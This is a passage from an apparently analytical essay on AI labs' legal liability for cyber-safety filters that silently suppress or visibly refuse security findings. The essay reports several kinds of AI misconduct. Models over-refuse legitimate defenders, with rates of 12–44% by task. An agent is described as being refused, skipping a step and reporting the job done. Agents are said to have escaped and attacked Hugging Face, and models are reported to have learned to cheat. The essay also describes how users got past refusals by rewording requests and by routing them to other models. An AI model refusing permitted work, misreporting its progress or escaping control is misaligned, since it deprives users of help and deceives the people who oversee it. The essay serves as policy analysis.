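| Other tools cut the added harm by attackers by 95% | $0.5m | $0.6m | $11.9m | Full answer |

The chance of discovery matters most for silent suppression. Courts charge 20 times as much for it as for a visible refusal, so silent suppression is cheaper for the lab when victims have less than a 1 in 20 chance of finding out. That threshold doesn't depend on the number or cost of breaches, but it rises if refusals also lose the lab business. If each refused defender costs the lab $5 in cancelled subscriptions, refusing visibly costs about $1.1 million in total, and the threshold rises to about 9%.

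But a former employee or an outside researcher could reveal a hidden filter to all its victims at once, and a lab that had budgeted for 4% of the claims would then face nearly all of them. If the victims proved fraud, juries could add punitive damages. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a jury added nine times the compensation, the lab would pay ten times as much whenever victims found out, and silent suppression would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were below 0.5%.

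As with the Hand formula, much depends on what attackers could do without the lab's model. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers lose little when a lab restricts its model, because they can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Saxe estimates that these are only a few months behind the best closed models, and thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams monitor and block them. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* adds that the Czech company Aisle reproduced the vulnerability findings of Anthropic's Mythos with a smaller, cheaper model and better supporting software.

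However, according to the security news site teiss, attackers in recent breaches tricked AI models into treating their requests as legitimate defence work, which has made labs wary of relaxing their safeguards. This suggests that the attackers could not have got the same help more easily elsewhere.

If Saxe is mostly right, liability could lead labs to refuse even when answering would do less harm. Suppose other tools reduce the harm that answering adds from $100 million to $10 million, while withholding still costs defenders $59.4 million. The lab would pay $1 million for answering everyone but only $0.6 million for refusing, so it would keep refusing. Refusing would be cheaper for the lab but more harmful overall whenever other tools cut the added harm by between about 41% and 94%.

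### Reasons not to look

The lab also has to decide how much to find out about its own filter. Suppose a $200,000 test would show whether the filter often deletes reports of simple flaws that it was meant to allow. The chance that it does is 30%, in which case a $3 million repair would save users $10 million.

The test is a good investment for society. Testing, and repairing the filter if necessary, costs $1.1 million on average ($0.2m + 0.3 × $3m), and leaving the filter alone costs users $3 million on average (0.3 × $10m). Whether the lab runs the test depends on what it has to pay for:

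| Liability rule | Lab's expected cost without the test | With the test | Does the lab test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays only for errors it knew about | $0 | $1.1m | No |
| It pays for every error | $3m | $1.1m | Yes |
| It pays for errors it knew about or should have found | $3m | $1.1m | Yes, if victims can prove their case |

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) considered a firm that can pay to learn how dangerous its activity is before deciding how careful to be. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm whether or not it investigated, so it has good reason to investigate. Under negligence, the incentive depends on what the court examines. If the court asks only whether the firm was careful enough given what it knew, the firm can lower its legal risk by knowing less.

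Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, found a similar incentive in the rules on causation. People who believe a chemical made them ill have to prove that it can cause their disease, and the manufacturer is often best placed to run the studies. If it never runs them, the victims may have no evidence. Wagner (2004) extended the argument to regulation, noting that existing laws often don't require companies to assess the harm they might cause but impose extra regulation on those that do.

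Requiring companies to publish what they learn may not solve the problem. Polinsky and Shavell showed in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that a firm may test more if it can keep bad results to itself. A law that made labs publish their filters' error rates could lead some of them to stop measuring those rates, unless it also required them to measure. Polinsky and Shavell found that compulsory disclosure made no difference under strict liability, because the firm would pay for the harm either way.

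Capability removal fares well under these theories because it leaves no deleted draft for a customer's lawyer to find. But a lab can't remove a skill as precisely as it can filter an answer. Suppose the training also withholds findings that the filter would have let through from another 200,000 honest users, and 0.1% of them lose $600,000 each. Defenders' losses rise by $120 million to $179.4 million, and the lab's liability at 2% rises to about $3.6 million. Capability removal then costs the lab more than visible refusal or trusted access. It still has a legal advantage over silent suppression, even though it does three times as much harm.

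A lab can reduce its liability more cheaply by keeping fewer records than by retraining its model. Suppose victims of silent suppression have a 50% chance of proving what happened if the lab keeps its logs for three years, but only a 4% chance if it deletes them after 30 days. Deleting the logs early then cuts the lab's expected liability from $5.9 million to $0.5 million. This makes silent suppression cheaper than a visible refusal without any change to the filter.

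A court would struggle to identify that motive, because labs also have good reasons to delete logs. Customers want privacy, and European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. But labs need logs to catch attackers and to show a jury how many of the people their filters stopped were criminals.

### Liability for failing to investigate

A defendant can be liable in negligence for what it should have known, even if it deliberately avoided finding out. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker who had handled asbestos for more than thirty years sued its manufacturers. A federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field and must test its product. The manufacturers could not defend themselves by saying they had never studied the danger to insulation workers.

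The same reasoning could apply to a filter. A lab doesn't have to know about the dental clinic's particular flaw to know that it should check how often its filter deletes reports of simple flaws. If the lab released the filter without checking, the clinic could argue that the failure to check was itself negligent.

American courts sometimes accept wilful blindness in place of knowledge when a claim requires it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied the design. The US Supreme Court held that the company could be treated as knowing about the patent, because it believed there was a high probability that one existed and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A lab would be in a similar position if it cancelled a test of its filter because its lawyers feared the result, but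 not if it had never thought of the test.

The weakness of this answer is that the clinic still has to prove what an investigation would have found. In the $200,000 test example, suppose victims have only a 30% chance of proving their case if the lab never ran the test. The lab's expected cost of not testing then drops from $3 million to $0.9 million, which is less than the $1.1 million cost of testing. The lab has a financial reason to test only if victims' chance of success is above about 37%.

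Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes using tort law to make companies investigate widespread harms they have chosen not to know about, as well as disclose what they already know. The proposal builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court can order a defendant to pay for research into the risks it created. Wagner wrote about chemicals, for which such studies can take decades. An AI lab that still had its filter could comply more easily, because it could run the filter on code with known flaws and count the deletions.

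### How often models refuse defenders

The invented case assumes that one in a thousand blocked defenders suffers a preventable breach. No published figure for this rate appears to exist, but there is evidence on how often models refuse defenders.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used a program to search the answers for phrases typical of refusals, and counted outright refusals, suggestions to consult a professional and vague advice that avoided useful detail.

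The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate also depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system, meaning changing it to make attacks more difficult | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

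The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They were responding to more than individual words, since Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals fairly well from the meaning of a whole request, but hardly better than chance from flagged words and claims of permission. Defenders have to describe attacks to stop them, so their requests often mean nearly the same thing as an attacker's.

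Telling the model about the permission seemed to backfire. Students who wrote something like "I'm on the blue team", the usual name for the defending side, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who didn't. When the researchers removed these statements and retried the same tasks, the rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to have permission, so the models may have learned to distrust the claim. The highest rate, 50%, was for requests with both flagged words and a claim of permission, but the published percentages imply there were only about ten such requests.

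All three models date from 2024 and have been replaced by much newer ones, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models refuse today. Labs now also rely heavily on separate classifiers, like those around Fable 5. The study also counted refusals rather than breaches. In a lawsuit, it would mainly help show what labs should have known. After March 2026, a lab could hardly argue that nobody had warned it that safeguards were blocking honest defenders.

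The study also describes how a visible refusal can become a silent one. A person who is refused can rephrase the request or do the work by hand. But an AI agent securing a system on its own might be refused, skip that step and report that the job is done. The lab would have disclosed the refusal to the agent, while the agent's owner would see only the report.

### Inconsistent blocking and moves to open-weight models

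More recent evidence comes from security professionals, many of whom work for companies that sell alternatives. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes complaints that models behave inconsistently even toward users the labs have vetted. The same request may get a detailed answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on another. Shortened answers are the most worrying for liability, because a user who doesn't know an answer has been shortened is in much the same position as a victim of silent suppression.

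Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told reporters that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Some apparent flaws cannot be reached in practice. A rule that lets a model point out possible flaws but not test them can therefore leave a small business with a long list of them without knowing which ones matter.

The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents. The company needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2,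 an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and attack data inside the company.

Hugging Face reported that AI let it finish an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group, says the switch still delayed the response and points out that most organisations couldn't have made it so quickly. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models. The company also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

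Other companies are preparing to switch models. TechTarget reports that security vendors are designing products that pass a request to another model when the first one refuses. In one exercise, staff at the security company ExtraHop asked AI agents to investigate attacks on a known Windows flaw, and many models refused. Most completed the task after the staff left out the flaw's name and described the suspicious network traffic instead, though one major model still refused. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready.

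These moves make a visible refusal less harmful to defenders, because a team with a second model loses minutes rather than the whole finding. But the second model may still miss the flaw. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found in its own tests that no single AI model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities. If the second model does miss it, the customer has almost nobody to sue, since developers usually release open-weight models free under licences that disclaim all warranties.

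### Trusted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI now lift some of their cyber restrictions for vetted users. The conditions are in Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's help pages for Daybreak, its suite of security products.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it covers | Some conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, checking that vulnerabilities are real | Identity check, data retention |
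| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Proof of expertise, background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, checking repairs | Review of identity and intended use |
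| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research | Separate approval |

Approval doesn't remove every block. Anthropic warns that users may still meet refusals for work their tier allows. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default after approval, and only users with Red get fewer refusals from its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Individual users also had to set up a physical security key by September 1, 2026, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. According to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations with Red must make staff log in through a single company-controlled system and need further approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model.

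The dental clinic might not need any of this, because every user could still scan their own source code with Anthropic's general models, according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page. If a filter blocked the clinic anyway, the clinic could apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. But Anthropic designed that tier for security teams, researchers and others who regularly do security work, and no one at the clinic does.

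The clinic also can't easily use someone else's access. Both programmes cover only internal work by default. A security consultant who used Anthropic's programme for clients would need a second approval, and the clients could receive only finished reports that the consultant's staff had reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers put their own questions to the less restricted model. OpenAI forbids customer-facing use of Daybreak access and directs companies that want it to a separate partner programme. Trusted access is therefore hardest to extend to the businesses that most depend on others for their security.

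Some eligible users object to the terms. Claude's safeguards stopped the software engineer techtipsy from finishing a fix for a flaw, and techtipsy complained that getting permission to protect their own product meant handing over a passport, waiting days for an answer and giving up any exemption from data retention. However, data retention has a legal benefit for users, because the records a lab keeps to watch for misuse by vetted users are also the evidence those users would need in a lawsuit.

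Vetting also weakens the lab's best excuse for withholding a finding. A lab that has checked a customer's passport and business registration can no longer say it couldn't tell the customer from a thief, though it could still say the customer might have submitted someone else's code. It has also asked what the work is for, which makes it harder to deny knowing that the customer would rely on the result. A vetted user would have a better claim than the clinic if the lab silently suppressed a finding.

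### What a refusal gives away

A refusal can reveal something about the code. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this guardrail-based vulnerability discovery and says that defenders can interpret and act on these signals. Attackers could presumably do the same.

Blocking more harmless files frustrates honest users, but it also makes each refusal less informative to a thief looking for flaws. Suppose a thief splits stolen code into 500 files, 10 of which contain a serious flaw, and submits them one at a time. If the filter blocks 9 of the flawed files and 49 of the other 490, the thief has 58 files to search, and the chance that any one of them contains a serious flaw rises from 2% to about 16%. If the lab uses a wider safety margin and blocks 196 of the harmless files, the thief has 205 files to search, and the chance is only about 4%.

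This is the strongest practical argument for silent suppression, since a thief who receives a clean report learns nothing, but it doesn't change the ranking in the first table. Suppose refusals let attackers cause $5 million of harm, 5% of what full answers would allow. Courts would charge the lab another $0.5 million, raising the cost of a visible refusal to $1.1 million. Even if refusals enabled as much harm as full answers, the lab's total cost would be $10.6 million, still less than the $11.9 million for silent suppression. The argument would be decisive only if the lab also expected most of its victims never to find out.

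### A safe harbour for disclosed restrictions

Legislators could offer labs a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Under this rule, a lab that told users when it had restricted an answer would not be liable for what it left out. A 2018 Ohio law similarly gives businesses a defence to certain data breach claims if their security programme follows a recognised standard.

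The main attraction of a safe harbour for visible refusals is certainty. Labs currently have to guess how courts would treat these refusals. If they feared that judges would start charging them for 20% of defenders' losses, answering everyone would become cheaper for them than refusing, at a cost of $100 million to attackers' victims. A safe harbour would remove that fear and still leave labs exposed to liability for silent suppression.

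The main objection to a safe harbour for refusals is that labs would restrict too much. They would not be liable for refusing defenders, even if their filters routinely blocked harmless work. The safe harbour would also discourage trusted access. In the invented case, trusted access costs a lab $0.2 million more than refusing everyone. Protecting only refusals would widen that gap to $0.5 million, because the lab would still be liable for attackers who got through its vetting. Legislators could reduce this problem by also protecting labs that vet users carefully, or by requiring labs to measure and publish how often they block honest requests before they qualify for the safe harbour.

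A safe harbour that accepted a general notice such as "answers may be incomplete" would protect labs whose systems silently suppress findings. Since 1995, American securities law has protected companies whose forecasts turn out to be wrong if they included "meaningful cautionary statements", but courts have refused to accept standard warnings that any company could have copied. A safe harbour for AI labs could similarly require a notice, beside the affected result, that the system withheld or restricted something.

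### Reporting to the maintainer

A lab could instead send the finding only to the software's maintainer, as in coordinated disclosure, so a thief learns nothing. Suppose 60% of the flaws in the invented case are in shared software, and maintainers repair half of those in time. Defenders' losses would fall by 30%, from $59.4 million to $41.6 million, and the lab would not have to vet anyone.

But the lab can't make a maintainer act. In July 2026 the AI security firm Mindgard published a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that it called "the vulnerability nobody seems interested in fixing". The post was titled *Cursor 0day: When Full Disclosure Becomes the Only Protection Left*. A human researcher can publish when a maintainer does nothing, but a lab that sent the report to keep the flaw secret would defeat that purpose by publishing.

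Custom software is another gap, because the user may be the only maintainer. Passing a finding on could also weaken the lab's defence, as reports to the government could. Labs might therefore ask for legal protection before agreeing to report flaws routinely, and legislators could grant it on the condition that labs tell users their review was incomplete.

### Insurance

Insurance could compensate users without requiring them to prove fault. If the lab in the invented case had two million subscribers, covering the defenders' whole $59.4 million would cost about $30 per subscriber a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. An insurer could charge less to a lab that refuses visibly, keeps its logs and tests its filter, giving the lab a reason to do so before any court required it.

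An insurer can reward a lab's care through the premium only if it can observe the lab's safeguards. Otherwise, the lab pays the same premium whether its filter is good or bad, and loses part of its reason to improve the filter. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) analyses both insurers that know how their customers behave and insurers that don't. Hidden filters are designed to be hard to observe, so an insurer would need a right to test them.

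Bajtelsmit and Thistle study how the availability of insurance affects a firm's decision to learn about its risks in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Information helps prevent accidents, but a lab that discovers a bad filter and has to tell its insurer may face a higher premium. An insurer that wanted labs to test honestly could promise not to raise the premium if the lab repaired the problem within, say, 60 days.

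Insurers may also be reluctant to sell the cover. Every customer uses the same filter, so a single mistake in it could produce thousands of claims in the same month. Insurance Business' *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (2026) reports that insurers had spent months asking who pays when an AI system misbehaves. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

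Section 533 of California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for losses that the insured company caused by its own wilful act. If a court found that a lab had hidden its filter to deceive customers, the lab would probably have to pay those customers itself.
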